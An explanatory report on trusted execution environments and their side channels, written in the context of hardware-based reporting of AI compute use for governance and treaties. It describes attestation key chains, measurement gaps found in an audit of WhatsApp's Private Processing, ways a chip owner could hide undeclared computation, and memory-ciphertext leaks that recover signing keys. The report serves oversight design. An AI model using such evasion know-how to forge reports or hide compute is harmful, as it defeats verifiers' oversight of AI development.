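# Side channels in trusted execution environments and their effect on hardware-based reporting of AI compute use

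## What compute-use reporting asks of a chip

Compute-use reporting is a proposed form of AI oversight in which whoever runs a set of AI chips gives an outside body a statement of what the chips computed, how much, and under which rules. In several proposals, the chip signs the statement so that the outside body doesn't have to rely on the owner's word. The signature would rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's other software and can prove to outsiders which software it loaded. TEEs are commercial products designed for cloud computing. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them, and how much this matters for compute-use reporting depends on which secret is extracted.

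### Why count computation

Governments that want some control over the most capable AI models have few physical things to regulate, because data, algorithms and finished models are files that can be copied easily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set computation apart. It is detectable, because training a large model takes a great deal of equipment and power. It is excludable, because a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer. It is quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough proxy for what the resulting model can do.

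The European Union's AI Act relies on the last of these. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the kind of additions and multiplications that neural networks perform) has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, on top of the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach the threshold in about twelve days, though real training runs are slower. The United States also had a reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the US threshold as 10^26 operations.

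A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Ansari puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, and cites a proposal to raise the European threshold tenfold. Developers can also gain capability from computation that isn't counted in a single training run, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's outputs or letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. People therefore disagree about whether operation counts are the right thing to regulate.

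According to Ansari, the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers to report their own compute use, and none had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### What a report has to get right

Research on closing this gap borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that owns or runs the chips and makes claims about their use. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or other party that checks those claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows the prover to be a company or, under an international agreement, a government that constrains the companies on its territory.

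The prover will not let others inspect its files, because model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a rival state would want them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore describes the ideal as a scheme that demonstrates one actor's compliance to another while keeping the most important secrets of both secure. A signed message from a chip is attractive because it could confirm a claim about a piece of work without revealing the work.

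In an example from Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), an entry in such a report records that a server used model M to produce outputs Y from data X at a given time. The entry uses cryptographic hashes in place of the raw data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents. Gloria Z then names three things that a verifier must be able to establish.

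- **Accuracy.** The entry is true: the job used the stated model and data, and took the stated amount of computation. Overstatement is a problem here as well as understatement, since a job that looks bigger on paper than it was leaves chip time over for something else.
- **Adherence.** The job, truthfully described, kept to the agreed rules. It ran a model that had passed its safety evaluation, for example, or passed every request through the required filters.
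- **Completeness.** No significant computation is missing from the reports, whether it happened on chips the verifier does not know about or in unreported hours on chips it does.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem in nearly the same way and point out that a prover who intends to cheat will try to evade the check least likely to catch it. The whole regime is therefore only about as good at detecting violations as its weakest check.

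Completeness is the hardest of the three to secure, and even a small omission can add up to a lot of computation. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose reports leave out one per cent of the work, or 10^17 operations a second. In ten million seconds, a little under four months, the unreported work reaches 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This could happen even if every report the verifier received was accurate and listed only permitted jobs.

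O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for what a chip could report. The simplest is compute accounting, in which a meter on the chip tracks clock cycles or some other sign of activity and the chip signs the reading. The chip signs with a private key that stays inside it, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. Workload classification goes further and tries to tell AI training from other uses. Detailed workload verification would let a prover show, for example, that it kept a forbidden dataset out of training or ran a particular safety test. All three need a place on the chip where measuring and signing can happen without interference, and the proposals use the TEE for this.

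### The trusted execution environment

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was an early statement of the idea for policymakers. It proposed that developers could use a TEE to credibly report training runs above a threshold. The TEE would assure the verifier that nobody had faked the information, and the user would not have to hand over sensitive data. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia were already selling chips with many of the needed features.

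On an ordinary rented server, a program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine, so whoever controls it can see customers' data. A TEE prevents this through isolation, meaning that the processor blocks all other software, including the hypervisor and the operating system, from accessing the protected region. The processor also encrypts the protected data before sending it to the separate memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, using keys that no software on the machine can read. The hypervisor still manages the memory but finds only ciphertext there. It can also still see which memory locations the protected program uses, and when.

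Remote attestation lets a customer check from a distance that the right software is inside a trusted execution environment. When the software loads, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement. The hardware can then sign the measurement with an attestation key, a secret signing key in the chip that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the signed message, called an attestation report, against the measurement it expected. In compute-use reporting, the verifier would take the customer's place, and the expected measurement would be that of monitoring software whose code the verifier had already examined.

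Four product families come up repeatedly. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which date from 2015, protect a single application. Intel's later Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization–Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which can run most software unaltered. Nvidia's Confidential Computing puts a TEE on the AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI work. On Nvidia's H100, it relies on keys fused into the chip at manufacture and produces attestation reports that a TEE on the server's main processor checks. Ansari considers it the most relevant of the four for AI governance because the computation that regulators care about happens on the accelerator.

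### When the owner is the suspect

These products are sold to protect customers from cloud operators. A hospital that moves its records to rented machines, for example, wants assurance that the operator's administrators cannot read them. The operator has physical access to the machines, but it would risk its business by tampering with them, and its locked cages and security cameras deter the occasional employee who might. It therefore made sense for the designers of TEEs to concentrate on hostile software.

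In compute-use reporting, the suspected party is the machine's owner. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a major aim of chip security has historically been to protect users from attackers, whereas monitoring for compliance makes the user a possible attacker. This attacker has the hardware for years, controls the building, employs the guards and chooses what other software runs. Under a treaty, it may be a state, which Gloria Z expects to have large intelligence services and influence over the hardware vendors.

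The chipmakers do not claim to resist an owner like that. All the main products exclude physical attacks from their threat model, the set of attackers and attacks that a designer undertakes to withstand. In October 2025 researchers showed that a device placed between a server's processor and its memory could compromise the confidentiality of encrypted data. In its bulletin on the attack, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a mitigation, explaining that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD had given the same answer to an earlier attack of this type. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Nvidia also excludes physical attacks.

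The exclusion covers only what the vendor promises, and vendors sometimes do more. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists mitigations for an attack that requires physical access. AMD supplied them as an extra layer of defence while still calling the attack out of scope. A verifier could hardly count on vendors doing this, though. Intel responded to the earlier memory attack by urging customers to protect their machines physically. That is sound advice for a hospital's cloud operator, but in a verification regime it would leave the party being verified in charge of protecting the hardware that reports on it.

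CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of the technology were not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It recommended matching the hardware to the setting. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, and in an openly adversarial one, they no longer care. A state that secretly breaks a treaty while hoping to keep its benefits belongs in the covert group. This makes the verifier's task somewhat easier, because the chips could be tamper-evident rather than unbreakable. Physical interference with a tamper-evident chip leaves traces an inspector can find, and Ansari argues for this standard by analogy with nuclear inspections. However, tamper evidence does not reveal attacks that run purely as software, because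 they involve no physical interference.

Existing products are some way from either standard. Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Using TEEs to attest to workloads is rated "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. This rating applies to governance-grade use on AI accelerators. Ansari based it on a review of published work, using the more cautious assessment wherever sources disagreed, and did not test any hardware. Physical inspection of data centres is rated "currently deployable". CNAS had estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years of dedicated effort to harden the technology adequately. Because the estimate depends on that effort being made, the 2026 rating does not show it to be wrong.

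Baker and colleagues are, if anything, more pessimistic about the chips now in use. They think the security features of the current and next generation are unlikely to be robust, and note that manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. They calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Two kinds of leak

Many of the known weaknesses are side channels, which leak information through a system's behaviour, such as its timing, power use or memory traffic, rather than through its intended outputs. If a calculation takes slightly longer when a secret bit is 1 than when it is 0, anyone who can time the calculation learns something about the bit, however good the encryption. Exploiting some side channels requires instruments attached to the hardware. Others can be exploited with software alone, and vendors promise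 only limited protection against those too. AMD's *SNPeek*, a bulletin on a research toolkit that traces side channels on production SEV-SNP machines, describes the techniques as already known, documented and outside the threat model. It also points to new protective features in the company's Zen 5 processors.

How much a leak matters to compute-use reporting depends on what information leaks. If it is workload data, such as model weights, training data or the questions people put to a chatbot, the harm falls on whoever owns the data. In commercial use that is the customer, whose data the product was mainly meant to protect. In compute-use reporting, the prover often owns both the machine and the data, so it gains nothing and deceives nobody by spying on its own model. A leak can still do harm when the machine holds other people's data, which may belong to a cloud company's clients or to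 the verifier. Baker and colleagues envisage a verifier running confidential tests on the prover's models, and a prover that could read the tests in advance could prepare its models to pass them.

If the attestation key leaks, the verifier no longer has reason to believe the reports, even if no model or user data has leaked. Gloria Z explains that anyone who has the hardware's key can in principle produce valid attestation reports for any measurement, even without possessing the chip. The prover could run one workload and send a correctly signed report of a different one, so a reporting scheme needs keys that the chip's owner cannot read.

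In some TEE designs, the attestation key is held in encrypted memory for part of the time, so a weakness in the encryption can also weaken attestation. The key is only a few dozen bytes, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a side channel far too slow to steal a model may still be fast enough to steal the key.

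## How remote attestation works and what a valid report proves

An attestation report is a signed file of about a kilobyte, and it is often the only information the verifier has about the machine. The conclusions a verifier can draw from it depend on where the signing key came from and what the hardware hashed before signing. AMD and Intel differ on both points, and AMD's procedure has fewer parts.

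### From a fused secret to a signed report

AMD uses tiny fuses to build secrets unique to each processor into the silicon during manufacture. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate computer on the same chip, signs attestation reports with a key derived from these secrets. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the Secure Processor starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware (the low-level software that operates a piece of hardware). The hypervisor cannot read the Secure Processor's internal state.

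The Secure Processor takes the measurement while the hypervisor is assembling a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The hypervisor supplies the initial memory one page at a time, and for each page the Secure Processor calculates:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each digest is an input to the next, so the final digest, which becomes the measurement, changes if any byte in the pages changes or if the same pages load in a different order. In a typical launch, the pages hold the CVM's firmware, its operating system kernel, a small initial file system, the start-up options and the initial state of the processor.

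Once the CVM is running, attestation takes five steps.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The CVM passes the nonce to the Secure Processor, which copies it into a 64-byte field of the report.
3. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip and various settings, such as whether the CVM permits debugging. It then signs the report with the attestation key.
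4. The verifier obtains certificates from AMD and checks the signature against them.
5. The verifier compares the contents of the report with what it expected.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain of certificates. Each product line has its own AMD Root Key, which signs a certificate for an intermediate key. The intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip's attestation key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, since anyone who controls the network could substitute a false one during a download. The verifier should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

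A correct signature shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. To interpret the measurement, the verifier must already know which value the approved software produces. That requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets a byte-identical file. A different timestamp in the file changes the measurement, even though the program behaves identically.

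The nonce prevents a prover from submitting an old report, but it does not show that the machine on the other end of the connection produced the new one. That machine could forward the nonce to another machine and return the other machine's report. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the usual defence, in which the CVM generates a key pair for the encrypted connection and has a hash of the public key included in the report. This ties the connection to the attested CVM.

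### A key that changes with the firmware

Firmware has bugs, and whoever controls a server can often reinstall an old version. AMD's products before SEV-SNP had one fixed signing key per chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that an attacker could therefore reinstall flawed firmware, extract the key and forge reports for any version. Updating the firmware did not prevent this, because the key stayed the same.

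SEV-SNP replaced the fixed key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is different for every chip and every firmware version. It relies on a hash function H being easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse. Suppose that there can only ever be three firmware versions, and call the chip's secret root seed R. The chip calculates a chain downwards from the newest version:

- T3 = R
- T2 = H(T3)
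- T1 = H(T2)

Each version's attestation key seed is a further hash of its link in the chain with fixed padding, so K3 = H(padding, T3), K2 = H(padding, T2) and K1 = H(padding, T1). At start-up, permanent code in the chip checks which firmware version it is about to run. It gives that version its own key seed and the next lower link, then blocks access to R and erases the higher links.

| Firmware version | What it receives | Key seeds it can calculate |
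|---|---|---|
| 1 | K1 | K1 |
| 2 | K2 and T1 | K2, K1 |
| 3 | K3 and T2 | K3, K2, K1 |

Suppose version 1 has a flaw that lets the chip's owner take over the Secure Processor, and version 2 fixes it. An owner who reinstalls version 1 can steal K1, but to get K2 they would have to find T2 by reversing the hash. A verifier who accepts only version 2 or later is therefore safe from the stolen key. The design does allow K1 to be calculated from T2, because an updated machine may need to sign under its old version until the certificate for the new one is in place.

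The real chain has 256 versions, numbered 0 to 255. The chip reaches the link for version v after 255 − v hashes. Firmware of that version receives the next lower link and a key seed made from its own link. The chip repeats this for three layers of software, so the final key depends on all their versions. The protection lasts only while R stays secret, and Shen and Qin extracted R from the first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone.

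### Intel's chain passes through SGX

Intel's TDX has one register for the measurement of a CVM's initial memory and four more for software that loads later. Each of the four starts at zero, and the CVM adds a measurement by replacing the register's value with a hash of that value and the new measurement. In a procedure called measured boot, the CVM's firmware records the operating system and its start-up options in these registers before starting the operating system. Each stage must correctly record the next, because a later program that isn't recorded leaves no trace in the registers.

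Only software on the same machine can check the report that TDX produces from these values, because the processor protects it with a secret that never leaves the processor. Before a remote verifier can check it, two enclaves (protected programs) running under Intel's older SGX technology must turn it into a quote, which is Intel's name for a signed attestation report.

The Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key. The Provisioning Certification Enclave certifies that key by signing its public half with another key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the Provisioning Certification Enclave derives the PCK from secrets specific to the machine and from the security version of its hardware and firmware. When a CVM requests a quote, the Quoting Enclave checks that the CVM's report came from the same machine and then signs it.

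Intel (2020) specifies the rest of the chain. A root certificate authority certifies two intermediate authorities, one for single-processor servers and one for multi-processor servers, and these certify each machine's PCK. A verifier follows the signatures from Intel's root to the intermediate authority, the PCK, the attestation key and the quote. It must also confirm that the nonce is correct, that Intel has not revoked any key in the chain, and that the firmware is up to date.

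The attestation key that signs a TDX quote belongs to an SGX enclave, so the quote can be no more trustworthy than SGX. Even if TDX isolates a confidential virtual machine perfectly, the key could leak from the enclave. On AMD's chips, the Secure Processor signs the report.

### What the signature covers

If the keys have stayed secret and the verifier has made every check, a valid report proves that a genuine chip running the reported firmware version loaded the reported software at launch. It also proves that the CVM supplied the nonce or other data in the report. Asad and colleagues list several things it does not prove, some of which matter more for compute-use reporting than for the cloud customers AMD had in mind.

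AMD's measurement covers the CVM at launch, but not file systems it opens afterwards, code it downloads, or changes made while it runs. If someone exploits a bug in the operating system an hour after launch, the CVM can still obtain valid reports with the original measurement. A training run can last for months, so a report from its first minute is weak evidence about the rest of the run.

The measurement also does not show whether the software follows the rules. Asad and colleagues call it an identity, not a statement about behaviour. The hardware measures a program with a hidden back door as accurately as any other, so somebody has to read the code. That is feasible for monitoring software that the verifier wrote or examined, but harder for an AI company's own inference software (the programs that run a finished model), because the company will want to keep much of it secret.

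The report doesn't give the machine's location either, but AMD's normal report contains the chip identifier, which a verifier could compare with an inventory of declared chips. Some cloud providers don't want customers to identify individual chips, so AMD offers them another signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificates omit the identifier. Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equally good evidence that the hardware is genuine. But a verifier who is counting chips can't tell from two VLEK reports whether they came from two chips or one.

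*Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) points out that an Intel quote is not directed at a specific verifier, and that anyone with Intel's root key can check it. Unless each verifier requires its own nonce, a prover could use the same quote to support different claims to several verifiers.

### What WhatsApp's measurement left out

A measurement can also omit things that affect the software from the start. The best-documented case is Private Processing, a WhatsApp service that lets an AI model summarise people's messages without letting Meta, WhatsApp's owner, read them. The model runs in CVMs on AMD SEV-SNP, together with Nvidia's confidential GPUs. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone checks the attestation while setting up an encrypted session with the TEE, which makes the phone the verifier.

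Meta had the security company Trail of Bits audit WhatsApp's Private Processing system before launch. The audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 findings from twelve weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the eight.

Two of the flaws were gaps in the measurement. The CVM loaded some of its settings from files after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the CVM run code that copied every message to another server. The CVM also accepted unmeasured tables from the hypervisor that described the available hardware. A false table could have given a non-existent device access to protected memory. In both cases the attestation would still have been valid, without anyone breaking a hash function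 or stealing a key, because the measurement was correct for everything it covered.

The other two concerned the phone's checks. The phone took the firmware version from the attestation report, where the firmware itself supplies it, and did not compare it with the version in AMD's certificate. This defeated the purpose of the versioned key. In the three-version example, someone with the stolen K1 could sign a report that listed version 3, and the phone would not detect that the certificate was for version 1. The report also contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into one CVM once could have reused its report and connection keys indefinitely, from a server anywhere.

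Meta fixed all four. It restricted the settings that the CVM accepts, added a start-up program that checks the hardware tables, compared firmware versions with AMD's certificates, and put a random value from each connection into the report. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were of low or informational severity.

Three further high-severity findings bear on compute-use reporting. Nothing tied the attestation to Meta's machines, so Meta had to add controls on which processors the system would trust. Outsiders could not reproduce the CVM image from its source, so they could not easily check the expected measurement. The software running the model did not verify the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

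Trail of Bits regards these as faults of implementation and deployment, not of the TEE concept, and expects other systems to repeat them. The audit is encouraging in that the auditors found the problems before launch and Meta could repair the serious ones. But Meta wanted its auditors to succeed, whereas a prover who intends to cheat would prefer such gaps to remain and may well be the party who assembles the software. The verifier would then have to find every setting that affects what the monitoring software records and make sure the measurement includes it. Gloria Z thinks gaps of this kind are perhaps the most likely way such a system would fail.

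Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services in CVMs, partly addresses this by putting a commitment to the configuration file in the start-up options, which AMD's measurement covers. A small program runs before anything else, enforces the configuration and collects attestations from attached devices. This extends the measurement to the settings, but does not help if someone later takes over the operating system.

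### One per cent of a data centre

Even a complete measurement describes only one CVM. The prover controls the hypervisor and, as Gloria Z notes, could use it to start a second CVM that runs a different model or bypasses the monitoring. The monitored CVM could not detect the second one, because the TEE isolates them from each other. AMD's attestation report has fields for the chip, its firmware and its settings, but none that lists the other virtual machines on the server.

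In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 accelerators that together perform 10^19 operations a second, and one per cent of this work goes unreported. The unreported work reaches 10^24 operations after about 116 days. It is equivalent to 100 accelerators working full-time on undeclared jobs, or to all 10,000 doing so for about 14 minutes a day. If the verifier requests a fresh report from the monitored CVM on every server every hour throughout, it will receive nearly 2,800 reports from each server. All of them can be valid, correctly showing genuine chips, current firmware, the approved monitoring software and the right nonces, while the undeclared work crosses the threshold.

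By the same figures, the data centre performs about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year at full speed, so a verifier must account for all but about 0.3 per cent of them to keep undeclared work below 10^24. With 100,000 accelerators, the margin shrinks to 0.03 per cent. In practice, undeclared jobs would run below full speed, which loosens these limits somewhat, but the verifier would probably still need to be very precise.

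AMD has an optional feature that lets the owner of a CVM sign the expected measurement in advance. The Secure Processor will then not start the CVM if the actual measurement differs. This prevents a wrong version of the monitored CVM from running, but the prover can still start another virtual machine without the feature.

SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so the hypervisor can stop a CVM or withhold its reports at any time. A verifier who receives no report cannot tell from attestation alone whether an accelerator is switched off or busy with undeclared work. To confirm that reports are complete, the verifier needs either a measurement of everything the chip does, across all virtual machines, or evidence from outside the chip.

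### Who can certify a key

All of this assumes that only genuine chips have certified keys, and the vendors decide which keys to certify. AMD, at least, also appears able to calculate its chips' private keys. Its servers generate each chip's certificate on request instead of storing it, even for firmware versions that AMD has not released yet, so that customers can prepare for an update. To issue such a certificate, AMD has to work out the public key that the chip will use in future, which implies that it holds the secret material from which both keys are derived. AMD says the system that generates the certificates uses hardware security modules, which are devices built to keep keys from leaking out.

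The VLEK signing key originates outside the chip, from seeds that AMD keeps for participating cloud providers. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes how a provider requests certificates and key material from AMD's servers.

Intel's access to the secrets behind the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) depends on the machine. On servers with several processors, Intel handles them at least once, during registration. The platform generates shared keys when it is assembled, and the firmware stores them encrypted under each processor's own hardware key. Intel's registration service also receives the shared keys in encrypted form and uses them to calculate the public half of the PCK. A field in the server's certificates records whether Intel's systems have kept the platform's root keys.

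A vendor could thus certify a key that exists in no chip, and so could a dishonest employee, a thief with the right access, or a government able to compel the company. Reports signed with that key would pass every check. Asad and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. Cloud customers may prefer this arrangement, because AMD has little to gain from reading their data and much business to lose.

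Dependence on the chip vendor could be acceptable for a national regulator that supervises domestic companies, but it is harder to accept in a treaty between rival states. Both AMD's and Intel's root certificates give an address in Santa Clara, California, so a Chinese verifier checking American data centres would have to trust that two American companies were not producing false reports for their own side. The dependence could also harm honest provers, because the vendors publish the lists of revoked certificates. A vendor under political pressure could add a foreign prover's keys to its list, which would make the prover's truthful reports fail verification.

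Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors based in one country is probably unacceptable under a treaty, and suggests requiring keys from several parties, so that a forger would need all of them to cooperate. Open hardware designs would let outsiders check the circuitry, but not learn who had kept a copy of a key. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from random variations in each chip, so that the vendor never has to generate it. Someone would still have to certify that the resulting public key belonged to a genuine chip, and could certify a false one.

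## Memory encryption and what its ciphertext reveals

The monitoring program in a compute-use reporting scheme has to keep some secrets from the machine's owner, especially the keys it uses to sign or communicate. While the program runs, those keys pass through ordinary memory modules, where encryption is their main protection. On current servers, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. The attacks below rely on this repetition and don't decrypt the memory. Researchers have used it to recover signing keys and to build working imitations of neural networks.

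### What the encryption hides, and from whom

AMD's servers encrypt data in the memory controllers, the circuits on the processor chip that handle traffic to the memory modules. Asad and colleagues explain that data in the processor's caches is plaintext and becomes ciphertext only as it leaves the chip. Each CVM has its own key, which the Secure Processor generates and loads into the memory controllers over a connection the hypervisor cannot use.

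AMD reached this design in four steps. The first version used a single key for the whole machine. A thief who removed a memory module couldn't read its contents, but software on the machine could still read everything because the controller decrypted it automatically. The second version gave each virtual machine its own key, which kept the hypervisor from reading that machine's data in memory. However, the processor still wrote the contents of its registers (its small internal storage) to memory unencrypted whenever the hypervisor took over. The third version encrypted the registers as well, and the fourth, SEV-SNP, stopped the hypervisor from altering or swapping a virtual machine's memory unnoticed.

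The hypervisor still decides which physical memory each CVM gets, so whoever controls the hypervisor knows where the data is. They can also read the ciphertext there as often as they like and compare successive readings, unless a newer option prevents this.

### The encryption formula

AMD's processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. A block with plaintext P at physical address a becomes the ciphertext

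C = E_K(P XOR T(a)) XOR T(a)

E_K is the standard cipher AES with the CVM's key K. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so applying the same string twice cancels it out. T(a) is a mask that the processor calculates from the address and a random seed generated at startup, according to *Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022).

The mask makes equal blocks at different addresses have ciphertexts that look unrelated, so an observer can't find every block of zeros in the CVM's memory by looking for repeated ciphertext. It also means that if an attacker copies an encrypted block to a different address, the block decrypts to nonsense instead of the original data.

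Suppose a program writes the same value to the same address twice. P and a are the same both times, K lasts as long as the CVM does, and the seed behind T lasts until the machine restarts. Nothing else goes into the formula, so the two ciphertexts are identical. Cryptographers call such a scheme deterministic and say it lacks freshness, meaning an input that is new for every write. AMD's newer processors use 256-bit keys and a standardised version of the formula called XTS. The longer key makes the cipher harder to break, but writing the same value to the same address still produces the same ciphertext.

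Like AMD's products, Intel TDX, SGX on Intel's newer server processors and Arm's equivalent use deterministic memory encryption, according to *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

### Why vendors gave up fresh counters

The first version of SGX did have freshness. It can be obtained by giving each block a counter n that increases with every write, and encrypting the counter along with the address:

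C = P XOR E_K(a, n)

Two writes of the same value then give different ciphertexts, because n has changed.

There are too many counters to store on the processor chip. If they are in ordinary memory, an attacker can save an old block with its counter and restore both later, and the processor will accept the outdated data. Designers prevent this with an integrity tree. Each node holds a check value for the nodes below it, and the top node never leaves the chip. To restore an old counter, an attacker would also have to replace every node above it, including the top node, which they cannot reach.

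According to *Obelix* (2025), this design was abandoned because it suits a TEE that protects a small amount of memory but does not scale to virtual machines with gigabytes of it. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, the counters take up 64 MB for a protected region of 512 MB, roughly what a personal computer with early SGX might have, and 128 GB for a region of 1 TB, roughly what a large server might have. If each node of the tree covers eight below it, the tree has eight levels for the smaller region and twelve for the larger, and reading a piece of data may require checking all of them. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the change to the extra space and delay. Other common methods hide repetition by chaining each block to the one before, which is unsuitable for memory because a processor must be able to read any block on its own.

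Without the counters, vendors lost integrity protection as well as freshness. AMD's replacement in SEV-SNP is a table with one 16-byte entry for every 4,096-byte page. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and where in that machine's memory it belongs. For 1 TB of memory, the table takes 4 GB, a small fraction of what the counters would need. The processor checks the table before allowing a write, so a hypervisor that tries to change a CVM's page triggers a fault. A CVM that reads its own memory gets either what it last wrote or an error.

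The table restrains software and attached devices whose requests pass through the processor, but not equipment that acts on the memory modules directly. It also doesn't apply when the hypervisor only reads a CVM's page. Asad and colleagues say the encryption already protects the content, but ciphertext can still reveal information about it.

### A slot that receives 0, 1, 0

Suppose a program stores a secret bit in one memory slot and writes 0, then 1, then 0 again. Each letter stands for a 16-byte ciphertext.

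| Write | Value | Ciphertext under AMD's formula | Ciphertext with a fresh counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | A | A |
| Second | 1 | B | B |
| Third | 0 | A | C |

With a fresh counter, the observer learns that three writes took place. Under AMD's formula, they also learn that the first and third values were equal and the second was different. If they know that the slot started at 0, they know all three values.

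Wichelmann and colleagues describe two attacks based on this. In the dictionary attack, the observer matches ciphertexts at an address with values they already know. For example, programs usually set fresh memory to zero, so the first ciphertext often means zero. Once the observer has recorded that ciphertext A means 0 and ciphertext B means 1, they can read every later bit stored at that address until the program moves the data or the machine restarts.

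The collision attack doesn't require a known value. The observer checks whether a write changed the ciphertext, and if it didn't, the new value equals the old one. Each check yields only a yes or no, but a program that handles a secret key bit by bit lets the observer make many such checks.

Both attacks depend on all 16 bytes of the block repeating. If the slot shares its block with data that changes constantly, such as a running count, the repetitions disappear. Some of the defences discussed below put such data in the block on purpose.

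### Why constant-time code does not help

The standard remedy for timing leaks is constant-time code, which performs the same operations on the same memory addresses whatever the secret is.

A typical building block is the constant-time swap, which exchanges two numbers p and q only if a secret bit b is 1. An ordinary program would test b and skip the exchange when b is 0, so its running time would depend on b. The constant-time version computes a value t, which is p XOR q when b is 1 and zero when b is 0. It then replaces p with p XOR t and q with q XOR t.

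Take p = 0101 and q = 0011, so that p XOR q = 0110.

- If b = 1, then t = 0110. The program writes 0011 to p and 0101 to q, which exchanges them.
- If b = 0, then t = 0000. The program writes 0101 to p and 0011 to q, the values they already had.

The program performs the same steps and writes to the same two memory locations whether b is 0 or 1, so its timing doesn't reveal b. But the ciphertext of p changes only when b is 1, so an observer can learn the secret bit by comparing the ciphertext from before the swap with the ciphertext from after it, just once.

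*Obelix* calls constant-time implementations particularly vulnerable to this channel. They always perform the write, at a fixed address and a predictable moment, so the observer knows where and when to look. In *CipherGuard*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the widely used library OpenSSL. Its code for ECDSA, a common type of digital signature, processes a secret number one bit at a time and performs a constant-time swap for each bit.

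Even values that a programmer tries to keep out of memory can end up there. A processor has few registers, so the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) moves values to memory when it runs out of registers. The operating system inside the CVM also saves all registers to memory when it switches between tasks, and a hostile hypervisor can force such switches. For the second problem, Wichelmann and colleagues report a fix that randomises where the operating system stores the registers.

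The attacker in these studies knows exactly which program is running, can pause it at chosen moments, and can read all of its encrypted memory. A cloud company might have to work to identify the program, but in compute-use reporting the prover already knows it, because attestation works best when the monitoring software is public and anyone can rebuild it. The prover also controls the hypervisor, so it can pause the program and read its encrypted memory.

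### From signing keys to neural networks

CipherLeaks (2021) was the first attack of this kind. It targeted the area where the processor saves a CVM's registers, and recovered keys from constant-time code running under SEV-SNP. AMD fixed it with a firmware update. In 2022, a systematic study by some of the same researchers showed that the same kind of attack was possible on any region of a CVM's memory. Later that year, Wichelmann and colleagues noted that this more general attack was still unaddressed. Jiang and colleagues list affected signature code in OpenSSL, WolfSSL, MbedTLS and the version of OpenSSH that Ubuntu 20.04 uses. The attacks need control of the hypervisor but no special equipment.

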